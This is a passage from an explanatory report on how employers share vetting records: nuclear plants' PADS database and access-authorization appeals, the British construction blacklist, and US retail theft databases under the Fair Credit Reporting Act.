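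If Ashby had ended Dunn's access unfavorably, he would need the newcomer's vetting even after 20 days. If he still held access at Ashby when he applied, Corley would need only his consent, proof of identity and current training. (Anyone who looks up these categories should know that the regulation calls the 120-day procedure an "update" and the 500-day one a "reinstatement", while the guideline uses the two words the other way around.)

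### How PADS and the rule developed

The industry's database, PADS, is older than the rule it now supports. *Nuclear Measurement plays an important role in Nuclear Power Plant staffing* (2010), a news brief from AREVA, which then administered the system, traces PADS to a group of utilities that wanted to staff their plants faster in the early 1980s. They agreed on a set of rules in 1988 and had PADS running by 1989. NEI took over its supervision in 1994, and by 1999 the whole US industry was using it. In 2010 PADS held records on more than 400,000 workers and served every operating plant, 104 by AREVA's count.

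The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first version of 10 CFR 73.56 in 1991. The NRC's *Access Authorization Programs* describes how the agency tightened the requirements after the September 11 attacks, with orders to all plants in February 2002 and January 2003. In April 2004, the NRC endorsed NEI 03-01 as guidance for complying. It issued a new version of the rule in March 2009 to incorporate the 2003 order's requirements, and gave plants until March 31, 2010 to comply.

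Two NRC actions in 2026 left the sharing system largely unchanged. In February the NRC reminded plants to verify foreign workers' immigration status before granting them access, according to PolicyRisk's *Regulatory Issue Summary* (2026). On March 30 it amended the access rule to cover reactors that use a new licensing route called Part 53. Some of those reactors can follow a separate one, 10 CFR 73.120, if they meet a further criterion, according to a filing on omb.report.

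### What PADS holds

The guideline's minimum list of data for PADS is mostly dates and statuses. For a worker with access, a plant enters his identifying details, citizenship and employer, the date it completed each check, and the company that holds the supporting records. When his access ends, the plant records the date and whether the termination was favorable. For a denial, it enters the date and the company that has the file. According to AREVA, PADS also holds radiation doses and training records.

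Corley could therefore see from this list when Ashby completed Dunn's psychological assessment, but not what the psychologist wrote. If Ashby had denied Dunn access, Corley would have to ask Ashby for the reasons, using the release Dunn signed. This limits what a careless or curious employee can find out from the database, but plants still enter some sensitive medical information, including the follow-up drug tests a worker has to take and whether he is in a treatment program.

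Plants must keep the underlying records for at least five years after a person's access ends. For someone with a five-year or permanent ban, the guideline extends this to 40 years unless the NRC decides sooner that the records are no longer needed. In finance, by comparison, the public can no longer see most former brokers' records after ten years.

### The agreement and the audits

Companies that use PADS sign a participation agreement that commits them to follow NEI 03-01. They also write the guideline into the security plans that the NRC approves, which makes it enforceable like a regulation. This common standard makes sharing practical because when Ashby records that it has completed Dunn's background investigation, Corley knows how many years Ashby covered and which questions it asked.

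To get access, workers sign a standard consent form that releases the participating companies and NEI from liability for authorized use of the information. Airlines may ask pilots for a similar release. The form must also state that workers keep their right to report safety concerns to the NRC.

Audits give plants some assurance that the others are following the standard. Each licensee must have its whole access program audited about every 24 months by people independent of those who run it. It must audit outside contractors' services about every 12 months, and its contracts must allow unannounced inspections. Plants can audit a contractor jointly or accept another plant's audit, but they have to obtain the report and check for services it didn't cover. Sharing audits saves dozens of plants from each inspecting the same screening company, but if one audit team misses a problem, every plant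 that accepts its report will probably miss it too.

The Nuclear Management Company's *Access Authorization Program* (2004) describes how one operator applied these rules. The company's staff had to end a worker's access before or at the same moment as they told him of an unfavorable termination, so that he couldn't go back inside afterward. Every month, supervisors received a list of the people they had sent into the plant and had to reapprove each person's access in writing. If a supervisor hadn't replied after 31 days, the company put those workers' access on hold.

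### When a shared record is wrong

Plants that share vetting results can pass on a bad check as easily as a good one. For example, an employee of a screening company might invent reference interviews for 40 workers, including Dunn. If Ashby accepted the reports and granted all 40 access, other plants would then rely on Ashby's entries in PADS.

Under the guideline, when Ashby discovers the fraud, it must identify everyone affected who holds access, notify each plant where they hold it the same day, and correct the shared records. The other plants decide whether to suspend the workers or just repeat the interviews. The reason given in the guideline is that plants relying on shared information need to know about such errors so that they can act too.

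The procedure starts only once somebody notices the problem, which could take a long time. Plants repeat character references after a gap of more than a year, but the regular five-year recheck covers only credit and criminal records. A worker without such a gap could therefore keep his access for decades even though his two reference interviews never took place. An audit might still catch the screening company, or a coworker might report the man's behavior.

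The guideline doesn't show how often such errors happen or how quickly plants find them. Because BrokerCheck is public, Egan and colleagues could test whether brokers' records predicted misconduct. Outside researchers can't run the same test on PADS, because only the worker, the companies involved, the NRC and a few others can see an individual's records. A long period without sabotage wouldn't show that vetting works either, since guards, locks and computer security also stop insiders. The case for nuclear vetting therefore rests more on the system's design than on measured results.

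### How NextEra lost access to PADS

Federal rules require plants to share access information but don't give them a right to use PADS, which is part of a trade association's program. This became important in January 2018, when the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) confirmed that Entergy and NextEra Energy, the parent company of Florida Power & Light, had decided not to renew their memberships (Energy News Network, *two utilities withdraw from leading nuclear energy trade group*). Employees of Entergy and Florida Power & Light had helped write the industry's guideline, according to the acknowledgments in an earlier draft of it, NEI's *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program* (2008).

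NextEra quarreled with NEI over lobbying, not vetting. NEI had supported a federal plan to subsidize struggling coal and nuclear plants, and NextEra thought its membership fee would pay for lobbying against its own interests. After NextEra left, NEI ended its access to PADS. According to Utility Dive, NextEra said NEI wanted $860,000 to let it use the database through March, and called this an "extortionate and coercive demand".

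On February 2, five days before a planned shutdown at St. Lucie, NextEra's companies sued. They argued that a 1995 agreement entitled them to use PADS whether or not they belonged to NEI, and that NEI was retaliating against them for leaving. They said that without the database they would have to screen applicants from scratch, and that the remaining users would also suffer because PADS would no longer be complete.

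NEI's chief executive, Maria Korsnick, denied acting in bad faith. She told Courthouse News that NEI had agreed to keep supplying the information NextEra needed to comply with federal rules, and would do so throughout each working week. Florida Power & Light said it had prepared for the dispute and that the shutdown would go ahead on time. Losing PADS seems to have made vetting slower and more expensive, but the company could still do it.

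Federal judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled for NEI on September 25, 2018. *Nuclear Trade Group Gets Quick Win In Database Access Suit* (Bolado, 2018) reports that NEI had acted within its contractual rights. CEO Update's *Judge dismisses data-access lawsuit against Nuclear Energy Institute* reports that the agreement NextEra had signed clearly stated that the database was for NEI members.

The ruling let NEI, a trade association, exclude NextEra from PADS, the main tool for meeting a federal duty, after a dispute about energy subsidies. Whatever NEI's motive was, any member that disagrees with its policies now has to consider that it could lose access to PADS. The exclusion could also weaken security at the plants still using PADS, because they would no longer find NextEra's records in the same place as everyone else's.

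PADS no longer appears to cover the whole industry. Rennhack (2022) wrote in *FFD...PAD*, a September 2022 post on a forum for nuclear workers, that neither Entergy nor NextEra used it. He also named Mirion Technologies as its administrator, after a series of mergers and buyouts. A forum post is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the court's ruling. Either company may have returned to it since.

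Plants outside PADS must still meet all the requirements in 10 CFR 73.56, including reporting damaging information on the day they discover it. If Dunn's last job had been at St. Lucie, Corley might have to get his record another way, such as with the manual transfer form that the guideline provides for database failures and for plants outside the system.

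## What a nuclear worker can do after being denied access

Suppose a coworker reports that Dunn, a welder at the Ashby plant, threatened a supervisor. Ashby's reviewing official believes the report and terminates Dunn's access unfavorably. Every other US plant must now keep him out until it has vetted him again as a newcomer.

An official at a second plant can still decide in Dunn's favor, but a plant with other welders to choose from has little reason to consider Dunn. Bill Phillips, who represented Exelon's workers for the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), was therefore exaggerating only a little when he called losing access "essentially a career-ender" in the union's *‘Unescorted Access’ Changes Threaten to Leave Nuclear Workers at Risk*. Dunn's best hope is to get Ashby's decision reversed.

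### Reading the file and asking for a review

Some of Dunn's protections apply before anyone makes a decision. Under paragraph (d)(1) of the access rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, investigators must tell him he may review the information they collect and let him correct anything inaccurate or incomplete. This would help if the FBI check had returned another man's conviction. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Access Authorization*, a plant also can't base its final decision on an arrest that ended in dismissal or acquittal, and no particular conviction automatically disqualifies an applicant.

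After an unfavorable decision, paragraph (l) requires Ashby to tell Dunn the grounds and let him add relevant information. If Dunn asks for a review, company managers must conduct one that is "impartial and independent." If he makes a written request under paragraph (m)(2), Ashby must also promptly give him all the information about the decision.

Ashby may black out private details, including the name of whoever supplied the information. Dunn could then read a claim that he had threatened a supervisor without learning which coworker made it, which would make it hard to show that the coworker had a grudge. But naming sources would discourage workers from reporting one another.

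Dunn can't have access during the review, and the rule sets no deadline for finishing it. A contractor hired for a few weeks of refueling work may win the review after the job has ended.

The rule limits who can learn about the decision. Paragraph (m)(1) requires Dunn's signed consent before Ashby discloses his information, with exceptions for the NRC, staff who need it for their work, the people deciding his review, and courts or police in certain circumstances. The public can't look up Dunn's record the way a broker's clients can use BrokerCheck to learn that he left a firm after an allegation. An unfavorable decision therefore harms Dunn mostly within the nuclear industry, where he has his experience.

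### Withdrawals that leave no trace

Plants often have to suspend someone's access for reasons that are not the person's fault. Ashby, for example, might suspend Dunn's access while it replaced the reference interviews that a screening company had invented. If other plants treated this administrative withdrawal as a denial, the screening company's fraud could shut Dunn out of the whole industry.

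Paragraph (o)(7) is meant to prevent that. Ashby must report the withdrawal to other plants, but may not record it, or describe it to anyone who asks, as a denial or an unfavorable termination. If the new interviews go well, Ashby must immediately remove from Dunn's access file, personnel file and other records anything that could link him to the withdrawal. The rule also bars plants from asking applicants about some past withdrawals, including those for an overdue recheck, unless the withdrawal is still in force or a plant later denied the person access.

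Form U5 offers nothing like this, which is why the broker Moreno's "yes" answers outlasted the review that cleared him.

The protection is weaker for accused workers. When a coworker's report raises doubts about Dunn, the official may withdraw his access administratively or terminate it while investigating, and the rule doesn't say how to choose. The duty to erase is also worded for withdrawals caused by an unfinished "background investigation element", which describes a missing reference interview better than an inquiry into an alleged threat. Dunn would therefore have a weaker claim to a clean record after being cleared of making threats than after a late credit check, although he would need one more.

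A denial stays on record even if the plant later reverses it. The NRC tells workers that the file must still be kept for at least five years if they get their access back.

### Whether an arbitrator can overrule the plant

Ashby's managers work for the company that made the decision, however impartial they try to be. Workers with a union contract may also be able to go to arbitration, because many contracts send disputes to an arbitrator whom the employer and union choose together. From 1991 to 2009, the NRC held that arbitrators could review access denials at unionized plants, and courts agreed, according to Justia's *Exelon Generation Co., LLC v. Local 15, Int'l Bhd of Elec. Workers* (2012).

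The NRC's 2009 revision of the rule put this in doubt. The revised rule stated that "only a licensee" shall grant unescorted access, and required an internal review without mentioning any other kind. Exelon, which ran several nuclear plants, concluded that arbitrators could no longer restore access, but Local 15 of the IBEW, which represented about 1,600 of its workers, disagreed.

One of the workers in *Exelon Generation Company, LLC v. Local 15, International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers* (Posner, 2012) had failed a drug and alcohol test and lied about his substance abuse, and another had lied about his alcohol abuse. Exelon dismissed both and revoked their access, saying the lies made them untrustworthy. The union took up their cases, and Exelon asked a federal court to declare that an arbitrator could not restore their access.

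The trial court sided with Exelon, but the federal appeals court in Chicago reversed in March 2012. It held that the NRC would not have abandoned such a long-standing and controversial policy without clearly saying so. According to Midpage's summary of the ruling, *Exelon Generation Co. v. Local* (2012), the internal review was a minimum that a union contract could add to.

Judge Richard Posner agreed that this was the law but called the result "disturbing". Under Exelon's reading, the company made the final decision on who was safe to let into a nuclear plant, and under the union's reading, a private arbitrator did. The NRC did not review the decision under either reading. Posner wanted a government body to hear appeals from both employers and workers, including workers without a union, whose employers, he wrote, had "carte blanche" to revoke their access.

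Posner was especially worried that arbitrators' need for business encourages compromise. Both sides have to accept an arbitrator, so one who gains a reputation for favoring workers or employers will stop getting cases. An arbitrator might therefore give a dismissed worker his job back, but without back pay and with a final warning. Such a compromise makes much less sense for deciding whether someone can be trusted near a reactor than for settling an argument about absenteeism. Posner suggested that an arbitrator should be able to restore access only after finding the worker right in every respect.

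Exelon then agreed to go ahead with three arbitrations but reserved its objections. The NRC had a request on file about whether Exelon's access criteria counted as safeguards information, a protected category of security details. If they did, an arbitrator might have trouble seeing the criteria Exelon had applied. The two sides were soon in court again, and Kennelly (2015), in *Exelon Generation Company LLC v. Local 15, International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers*, sent another group of disputes to arbitration.

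### The rule that the NRC abandoned

After the industry lost in court, its trade group, NEI, petitioned the NRC in January 2013 to limit outside review of access decisions. NEI then withdrew the petition but kept the right to file another, according to a notice about this section of the Code of Federal Regulations. In November 2015, NRC staff recommended a fast-tracked rule that would give licensees the final decision.

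Thirty senators and 133 members of the House signed letters opposing the idea. In June 2016 the NRC's commissioners voted 3–1 to begin work on a rule, but at the normal pace. They told the staff to consult the unions and include a "robust appeal process" for workers. The chairman, Stephen Burns, voted in favor but wrote that he had yet to be convinced that a change was needed.

At a public meeting in November 2016, the companies' representatives said that outsiders lacked the expertise to judge these cases and that the licensee was accountable for whoever it let in, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2016). They argued that a plant might violate NRC rules if it obeyed an arbitrator and readmitted an untrustworthy worker, but might face a charge of unfair labor practices if it refused. They also described their internal reviews as thorough.

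Union representatives called those reviews a "rubber stamp" and said that workers generally weren't told why they had lost access. If that is accurate, plants were breaking the rule's requirement to disclose the grounds. The unions mainly argued that a company could end a person's career in the industry by labeling a minor offense untrustworthiness, and that nobody outside the company would review the decision. They challenged anyone at the meeting to name one case in which arbitration had made a plant less safe.

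Rayment (2016), an official of another IBEW local, gave the NRC two examples from an Exelon plant in New Jersey. In the first, a supervisor reported that a woman had thrown a coffee cup against a wall in anger, and the company's security staff restricted her access. In the second, a man who had been sent home ill objected when the company demanded a doctor's note, and he lost his access after his supervisor reported his behavior. The union and the company investigated together and found that the first supervisor had grossly exaggerated and that the second had ignored the company's procedures. Both workers got their access back.

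These are a union's accounts of cases it won through the grievance process, and they don't mention an arbitrator's ruling. Still, they weaken the argument about expertise. Finding out whether a woman threw a cup doesn't require an understanding of reactor security. Expertise matters more in a case like that of Exelon's two drinkers, where the lie was known and the question was how much risk it implied. An outsider is well placed to settle the facts, but the licensee has a better claim to decide how much risk to accept.

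The IBEW also gave the NRC figures covering 32 years, which the agency reported in *Access Authorization and Fitness-for-Duty Determinations* (2019). Over that period, 371 members lost their access and their jobs, 46 of them went to arbitration, and 14 returned to work. None of the 14 had harmed safety or security. The list was incomplete because it relied on what local unions supplied and left out other unions and people who acted alone.

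The figures show that arbitration seldom put anyone back in a plant, but they can't show that arbitration was safe. Even if one in ten reinstated workers caused a serious problem, there would be about a 23 percent chance that none of 14 did. The figures also can't show how often plants make mistakes. Arbitrators reinstated 30 percent of the workers who used the process, but those with good cases were probably more likely to use it, and some may have returned through the compromises that worried Posner.

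Exelon reported four cases in which arbitrators had reversed its decisions. In one, the arbitrator ordered it to remove disqualifying information from the industry's shared database. Exelon did so, but the worker never returned. The NRC then found that Exelon had violated the access rule, which requires plants to keep such information in the database, but did not issue a formal citation.

This limits what a worker can gain from arbitration. An arbitrator may be able to restore Dunn's access at Ashby, but Ashby risks breaking federal rules if it deletes the accusation from the shared record. Paragraph (o)(6) lets plants "correct or augment" shared data, so Ashby could add that the arbitrator rejected the accusation. Corley would then see both entries and make its own decision.

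The commissioners voted 3–1 on August 7, 2019 to abandon the rule. Their staff no longer thought that reversals by arbitrators posed a significant threat, partly because plants had other defenses against insiders. The staff estimated the average net cost of a new rule at $4.5 million. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Ends Rulemaking on Third-Party Reviews of Access Authorization, Fitness-for-Duty Determinations* (2019), Commissioner Jeff Baran maintained that the NRC had always allowed arbitration. Commissioner Annie Caputo dissented, arguing that the agency should not keep a "muddled status quo" in which obeying an arbitrator could mean breaking a regulation.

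The NRC was right not to ban arbitration on this evidence, but Caputo identified a real problem, as Exelon's violation shows. The commissioners could have kept arbitration and still told plants what to do with the shared record after a worker wins. They also dropped the stronger appeal process they had asked for in 2016, because the agency decided its existing rules were adequate.

### Suing over the shared record

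The NRC said in 1991 that a person wrongly denied access to a plant could sue in state or federal court, as the Seventh Circuit noted in *Exelon Generation Co v. Local 15* (2012). Workers who have sued over their entries in PADS have had little success.

Charles Kinser had worked at about eight nuclear sites over more than twenty years. In May 2009 the contractor Bechtel dismissed him from a project at the Watts Bar plant during an investigation into false claims for living allowances. He applied for about a dozen jobs that summer and heard nothing until August, when one employer told him there was "a restriction out there in PADS". The Tennessee Valley Authority, which ran the plant, had denied him access on July 31 for giving his employer false information. It sent its letter to the wrong address, and Kinser said he received it only on November 20.

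Kinser sued for defamation a year after that date. In *Kinser v. Bechtel Power Corp*, Collier (2012) dismissed the case because Tennessee allows only one year for such claims and Kinser had known enough to sue before the letter came. The court did not decide whether he had lied about his allowance.

Kinser's case shows how much the right to a review depends on the plant successfully notifying the worker. He had lost months of work before he saw the official reason. He could have found out what PADS held sooner, because the consent form he had signed entitled him to a free printed copy of his record within ten working days of a written request. It also entitled him to have anything he could show was wrong corrected.

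Jairus Greene sued in time but lost. He worked at Entergy's Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, where he tested positive for marijuana seven times without penalty because he had a prescription for a related drug to treat glaucoma. In September 2021, two months after the prescription had expired, he tested positive again, and a laboratory found a compound that occurs in marijuana but not in the drug. Entergy suspended his access for two weeks, then revoked it permanently after another violation in January 2022, and recorded both decisions in PADS. (This casts some doubt on the claim in the forum post from later that year that Entergy didn't use the database.) Greene said that Entergy was retaliating against him for refusing to falsify safety reports, and that someone had tampered with his samples.

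In *Greene v. Entergy Operations, Incorporated* (2025), the Fifth Circuit found no evidence for either accusation. Greene's defamation claim failed because he hadn't shown that the entries were false, and the court would not punish Entergy for reporting what federal rules required. His claim for interference with his employment failed because he had signed a PADS consent form that included a liability release. Another federal appeals court had enforced the same kind of release against an Exelon worker in 2012.

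The release gives nuclear companies more protection than New York's absolute privilege gives brokerages, because it also covers interference claims like the one that helped Luckett keep his award. It might not cover a deliberate lie, since that would hardly be an "authorized" use of the information. But Greene never challenged the release's validity, and the court didn't have to decide its full scope.

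Workers have done better by suing over the denial itself as disability discrimination. Ryan Thomas, an emergency preparedness specialist at a Constellation plant, said the company revoked his access and dismissed him because he had post-traumatic stress disorder. Constellation argued that he couldn't legally do the job without access. According to HR Dive, the court replied that this argument assumed the denial was legitimate, which was the point in dispute. Bloomberg Law's *Constellation to Face Nuclear Site Worker’s Disability Bias Suit* (2025) reports that the judge let the case proceed in June 2025, though Thomas still had to prove his claim.

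Other courts have been more willing to accept the plant's decision. In a case described in Morgan Lewis' *Third Circuit Affirms Priority of NRC Public Health and Safety Requirements*, a security officer named McNelis lost because, without access, he was not "qualified" for his job under disability law. But the Ninth Circuit (2026) upheld a jury's verdict for a guard at a nuclear laboratory in Idaho, after the contractor running the site revoked his fitness certification over prescription painkillers. The laboratory belongs to the Department of Energy and has its own rules, but the verdict shows that courts can review a fitness decision without taking over nuclear security.

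### How fair the procedure is

Dunn gets more from Ashby than a broker gets from a former firm. He can learn why he was denied access, read most of the file and require a review of the decision, all without having to hire a lawyer. The rule therefore provides two items on Judge Friendly's list, notice and a chance to answer, although Dunn may get them only after he has lost his access.

The system falls short on Friendly's first item, an unbiased tribunal. A union contract may give Dunn an arbitrator. Without an arbitrator, the only people who must reconsider the evidence are managers at the company that accused him. The NRC doesn't routinely review denials. It invites workers to file an allegation if a plant broke the rules, for example by refusing an independent review, but managers can follow every rule and still believe the wrong witness. Dunn may also have to argue against restricted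 criteria that he can't read.

Plants could fix much of this and still decide whom to admit. An independent fact-finder could decide whether Dunn made the threat, and could have access to the coworker's name even if Dunn never learned it. Ashby would still decide whether someone who had made such a threat was safe to admit. If the fact-finder found that Dunn had not made it, Ashby would have to enter that finding in PADS, where Corley and every other plant could see it.

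## When employers share records in secret: the British construction blacklist and US retail theft databases

Nuclear workers who lose access have a right to be told why, but the British construction workers in the Consulting Association's files didn't know the files existed. From 1993 to 2009, the association checked job applicants' names against these files for many of the country's largest builders. In the US, retailers pooled records of employees who had admitted to theft, and some of those employees learned of the record only when another store turned them down.

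### Who ran the Consulting Association

The history comes mainly from *Blacklisting in Employment* (2013), an interim report by the House of Commons Scottish Affairs Committee. The report traces the Consulting Association to the Economic League, a group formed in 1919 to oppose what its members saw as subversion. After a national strike in the early 1970s, construction companies paid the League to keep files on people who might disrupt their sites. The League closed in 1993, and several of those companies set up the Consulting Association to continue the service. They hired Ian Kerr, who had worked for the League since 1969, to run it.

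The builder Sir Robert McAlpine Ltd lent the association £10,000 to buy the old files and provided another £10,000 for start-up costs. One of the company's directors, Cullum McAlpine, became the association's first chairman. He told the committee that some members had objected to buying the files because they contained political information, and that Kerr had promised to edit them. But the cards that investigators seized in 2009 still included notes from the 1970s about men's supposed communist sympathies.

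Members paid an annual fee, initially £3,500, plus £1 to £2.20 for each name they checked. More than 40 companies used the service. A court later heard that they had paid £478,937 between April 2006 and February 2009, according to Building's *Information Commissioner to serve Enforcement Notices*. Skanska, one of the heaviest users, estimated from its invoices that it had made about 66,000 checks.

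### How a name check worked

A company that wanted 20 workers might receive 50 applications. Its personnel staff faxed the names to Kerr, who looked for them in a card index of about 3,200 people. He then telephoned the company, usually to say "all clear". If he found a card, he said "all clear" except for that name and ended the call.

Kerr then rang the company's main contact, normally a senior manager in human resources, and passed on the information on the card. He kept this information from the staff who had sent the list. The applicant heard nothing about the check, and users destroyed the day's lists every evening.

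Kerr told the committee that a card didn't automatically keep anyone out of work. He said some companies ignored information that was old or minor, or that came from a manager they considered too harsh. The committee called this defense "evasive wordplay", and its extracts from the cards support that judgment. One card described a man who had let himself be "drawn along" by events during work on London's Jubilee Line, but was not in the "front line of action". The same file appears to list seven companies that did not employ him between 2001 and 2008.

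Another card shows how much difference a chance to answer could make. It concerns a man who got something like an appeal because he happened to be friends with the project manager. When a company turned him away in 2005, he asked his friend why, and the friend told him he had failed the company's "security processing". The friend then told the company that the man was one of the best workers on the site, and the company decided only to "note and monitor" him.

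### How people who reported hazards came to be listed

Some entries came from managers and a few from union officials. Kerr also collected names from left-wing newspapers and magazines. Many cards recorded union activity or politics, such as selling the *Socialist Worker*. Others contained gossip, such as a remark that a man's girlfriend had been in several marriages of convenience. Some contained no accusation, and one card identified a man only as somebody's son.

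Several entries concerned safety. One worker had shown "signs of militancy over safety" after starting a job. Another had raised health and safety issues with a site manager. Others had been safety representatives, whom workers choose to raise hazards with management. Carillion, a large builder, admitted that managers at two of its subsidiaries had supplied information about Dave Smith while he was a safety representative for the construction union UCATT, according to SHP's *Pressure builds on ICO to act on blacklisting*.

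Companies had joined to protect themselves from disruption. Balfour Beatty, another large user, told the committee that unlawful acts on its sites had caused major problems for customers and staff. But a worker who stops a job over unsafe scaffolding can delay it as much as one who leads an unlawful strike, and a builder that finishes late may owe its client a penalty. The association had no definition of a troublemaker that distinguished between these two workers. A worker could also be described by the manager whose site he had criticized, and nobody asked him for his account.

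Skanska's former human resources director reportedly said that he had only requested information about health and safety. The committee couldn't tell what he meant. A construction company has good reason to ask whether a crane operator has ignored safety rules, but a card that mentions "safety" might describe someone who caused a danger or complained about one.

The extracts don't establish why each safety representative was on file, because many of them were also active in unions and disputes. There is also no count of accidents that happened because workers kept quiet. The committee began its inquiry after hearing, during earlier work on safety in Scotland, that people who raised concerns risked losing future jobs. A worker who believed this had a reason to say nothing about a hazard, even if he had never heard of the Consulting Association.

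Objecting to the checks could be risky too. Alan Wainwright, a manager at a Balfour Beatty subsidiary, complained to his head office in 2005 that it was vetting recruits for union militancy. He resigned the following year and told the committee that he had then ended up on a blacklist and could not get work.

### The raid and its consequences

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the system from a *Guardian* article in June 2008. It traced the association to Droitwich and searched its office in February 2009. The warrant covered only the blacklist of construction workers, and the lead investigator estimated that his team took 5 to 10 percent of the documents. Kerr later confirmed that he had also held files on environmental activists. The ICO did not seize those files, and they no longer exist.

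A court fined Kerr £5,000 for processing personal information without registering with the regulator. This was the only sanction the data protection law then allowed, according to Out-Law's *Builders' blacklist compiler fined £5,000 under DPA*. The fine equaled about 1 percent of what companies had paid the association in its last three years, and Sir Robert McAlpine Ltd paid it for him. The ICO ordered fourteen companies to stop using the data but did not fine them. Skanska received no such order. Skanska and Balfour Beatty told the committee they had held no individual employee responsible.

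Most of the people listed still didn't know. The ICO invited anyone who suspected they were on file to get in touch, and 2,400 people phoned. By the time of the committee's report, it had matched 198 of them to a card, about 6 percent of the names on file. The committee criticized the ICO for leaving victims to make the first contact. The ICO later announced that it would contact 1,200 people itself, according to IBTimes UK's *ICO to Contact 1,200 Potential Blacklisted UK Construction Workers*. Many other cards were too old or incomplete to identify anyone with confidence.

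Compensation took longer. Carillion accepted that Dave Smith had been blacklisted, but he lost his employment tribunal case because he had been employed by a subcontractor. The companies denied legal liability and offered victims up to £100,000 each. UK Parliament's *Unilateral blacklisting compensation scheme an "act of bad faith"* (2015) reports that the committee condemned a scheme launched by eight of the companies, partly because its publicity implied that the unions had agreed to it. In 2016, seven years after the raid, three unions settled with the companies for a package "worth millions of pounds", according to the ICO's *Construction employment deny list*.

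The government had meanwhile banned blacklisting through the Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010, which cover lists of people who belong to unions or take part in union activities. The regulations wouldn't obviously help someone whom employers had listed only for reporting a hazard. UK Parliament's *Blacklist the Blacklisters, say Scottish Affairs Committee* (2014) records that the committee also wanted public bodies to deny contracts to companies that had not made amends.

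### Theft admissions in US retail

American retailers attributed about $15 billion of missing merchandise to employee theft in 2011, according to News Sniffer's *Retailers Track Employee Thefts in Vast Databases*, a copy of a 2013 *New York Times* report. Stores often dismissed suspected thieves without calling the police, so a criminal record check by the next store would not reveal the suspected theft. Target, CVS, Family Dollar and other companies used databases such as Esteem, which LexisNexis operated until 2013, to check for such cases.

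In *Goode v. LexisNexis Risk & Information Analytics Group, Inc*, Judge DuBois (2012) described how Esteem worked, taking the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage of the case. Member stores had to pay a fee and contribute reports of theft. They could submit a report only if they had referred the case for prosecution or the employee had admitted guilt in a signed statement. When another member asked about an applicant, LexisNexis looked for a match and scored the person by criteria it had agreed with that member. A low score made the applicant "noncompetitive".

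Keesha Goode, a clerk at the discount store Forman Mills, lost her job in 2008 after the store accused her of failing to ring up $34.97 of a former colleague's purchases. She told the *Times* that security staff had questioned her for nearly two hours and that she wrote a statement because she feared jail. The next year she applied to Family Dollar and learned by letter that her Esteem entry recorded a "verified admission" of theft. She replied that she had stolen nothing. LexisNexis answered that it had reinvestigated and that the entry was accurate.

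Victoria Goodman signed a statement at Dollar General in 2006. Part of it described a theft, and another part, in different handwriting, read "I really thought I bought the fan". She then worked at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for three years. When she applied for a promotion in 2009, Rite Aid checked the Esteem database and dismissed her. She got her job back through a union grievance.

A store that didn't involve the police needed a signed admission before it could report anyone. This requirement could protect innocent employees, since most wouldn't want to confess, but it also gave the store's security staff a reason to press for a signature. An employee might comply if she thought that signing would keep her out of jail. Plaintiffs in a suit covered by Courthouse News complained that LexisNexis had no rules on what counted as an admission or how stores could obtain it. In her statement,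 another worker, Kyra Moore, said only that she had picked up socks, left them at the checkout and never returned to buy them.

### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires

Unlike Kerr's card index, these databases operated under a law that gave workers rights, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Act covers reports that employers use in hiring, promotion and dismissal, as well as credit records. It applies to any "consumer reporting agency", a body that regularly collects or evaluates information about people to supply reports on them to others. This includes nonprofit cooperatives and bodies that charge fees or dues, so an industry can't avoid the Act just by running its database as a nonprofit.

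The Act can cover information that has nothing to do with money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, treated the screening company HireRight as a consumer reporting agency because its reports dealt with people's reputation and personal characteristics and helped employers decide whom to hire, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Obtains Second Largest Civil Penalty Under FCRA*. The Act does not cover an employer that describes only its own experience with a worker. Forman Mills could therefore have made its accusation to Family Dollar in a telephone reference without triggering the Act, but LexisNexis could not collect and sell the same accusation without triggering it.

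The duties follow the order of a background check:

- **Consent.** Before an employer obtains a report, it must tell the applicant in a separate written notice and get written permission.
- **Accuracy.** The agency must use reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible.
- **Notice before adverse action.** An employer that intends to reject, dismiss or refuse to promote someone because of a report must first send that person a copy and a description of their rights.
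- **Access and dispute.** The agency must show people their files on request. If someone disputes an entry, the agency generally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete what it finds to be wrong.

Consent to a background check comes too late to solve the main problem with theft admissions. Goode's permission would have let Family Dollar look her up, but the Act didn't require Forman Mills to ask her before adding her to the database. The duty of accuracy is also harder to apply to an accusation than to a conviction. An operator can easily confirm that its entry matches the store's report, but to find out whether Goode stole anything, it would have to examine the evidence, much of which was held by the store that had accused her.

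Congress added an exception to the Act in 2003 for investigations of employee misconduct. Employers had worried that they would need a suspect's permission before an outside investigator could begin an inquiry. The exception covers reports to an employer about suspected misconduct at work, or about compliance with laws, industry regulators' rules or the employer's existing written policies. The employer doesn't have to get the employee's consent or give advance notice. If it acts against the employee, it must give them a summary of the report, but it can withhold the names of the sources.

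The exception applies only if the report is shared with no one except the employer, its agents, government bodies, industry regulators, and anyone else to whom the law requires disclosure. Forman Mills could have used it to have an outside firm investigate Goode, but the exception would not have covered a database that passed the results to Family Dollar.

### What the lawsuits and regulators achieved

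Goode and Goodman sued LexisNexis under the Act, and in March 2012 Judge DuBois let most of their case proceed. LexisNexis argued that only the employers made employment decisions. DuBois replied that, on the facts alleged, the employers did no review of their own after LexisNexis scored someone, so the score was an adverse action and LexisNexis had sent its notice too late.

He contrasted this with an earlier case in which IBM had told an applicant about a conviction in his report and considered his explanation before withdrawing a job offer. That notice was useful because IBM could still change its mind. Goode and Goodman received letters telling them to contact LexisNexis, and nothing in the complaint suggested that either employer learned of the dispute.

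DuBois thought the law on scoring was unclear enough that the women could recover only their actual losses for that violation. But he held that they could seek punitive damages for a willful violation over the admission statements, which were the only evidence behind the entries and which LexisNexis had not provided when asked.

The case ended in a settlement, which DuBois preliminarily approved in August 2014. Law360's *LexisNexis, Retail Workers Get Nod For $2.38M Settlement* reports a total of $2.38 million. About 3,000 people who had asked for their files or disputed an entry were to receive roughly $800 each, according to Bucher (2014). Others who had received a notice based on Esteem would get no money but could still sue individually. LexisNexis also agreed to suspend the database and to adopt stricter safeguards if the company ever revived it.

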